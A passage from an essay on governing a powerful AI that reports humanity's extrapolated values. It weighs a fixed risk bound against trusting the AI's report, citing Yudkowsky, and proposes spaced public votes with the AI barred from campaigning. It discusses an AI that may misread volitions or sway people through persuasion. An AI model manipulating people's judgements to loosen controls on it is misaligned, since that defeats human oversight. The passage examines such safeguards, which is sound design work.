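A tight bound may not be worth having even if it works. Suppose the AI reports that informed people value the restricted world at 95 and so accept a 5% risk, and a technology arrives with a 3% risk. A 2% bound would keep the ban. If the report is right, people lose 2 points as a result. If they really value the restricted world at 98.5, they are better off by 1.5 points. An expected-utility maximiser would therefore want the bound to apply only if the report had less than a 43% chance of being right. Suppose instead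 that the AI reports a limit of 80% and would permit a technology with a 50% risk. By the same reasoning, the bound is worth having if the report has less than a 62% chance of being right. A loose bound that rules out only extreme results is therefore easier to defend than a tight one.

The bound's main advantage is that nobody has to judge how reliable the report is, which people may be unable to do if the AI is very persuasive. Its main drawback is that it makes today's judgement permanent. Yudkowsky refused to write a list of inalienable rights into the initial dynamic because he thought he would get at least three out of ten wrong. Yet he guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition might adopt a Bill of Rights and bind every later system to it, even if people changed their minds. If people chose a risk bound in this way, making it permanent would be easier to justify. But it wouldn't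 protect them from an AI that misreads volitions, because the same AI would be reading the volition that chose the bound.

A mistaken bound could also be disastrous in itself. If it kept humanity from ever developing the technologies it needed to prosper, that might count as a permanent collapse of human prospects, which the AI exists to prevent.

A compromise would be to let living people, but not the AI, loosen the bound. They could vote twice, several years apart, with the AI forbidden to campaign. Since the effect of a single conversation with an AI mostly fades within months, a long gap might weaken the influence of any one attempt at persuasion. The gap wouldn't undo the effects of living under the bound, and people who had grown used to the bound would probably vote to keep it.
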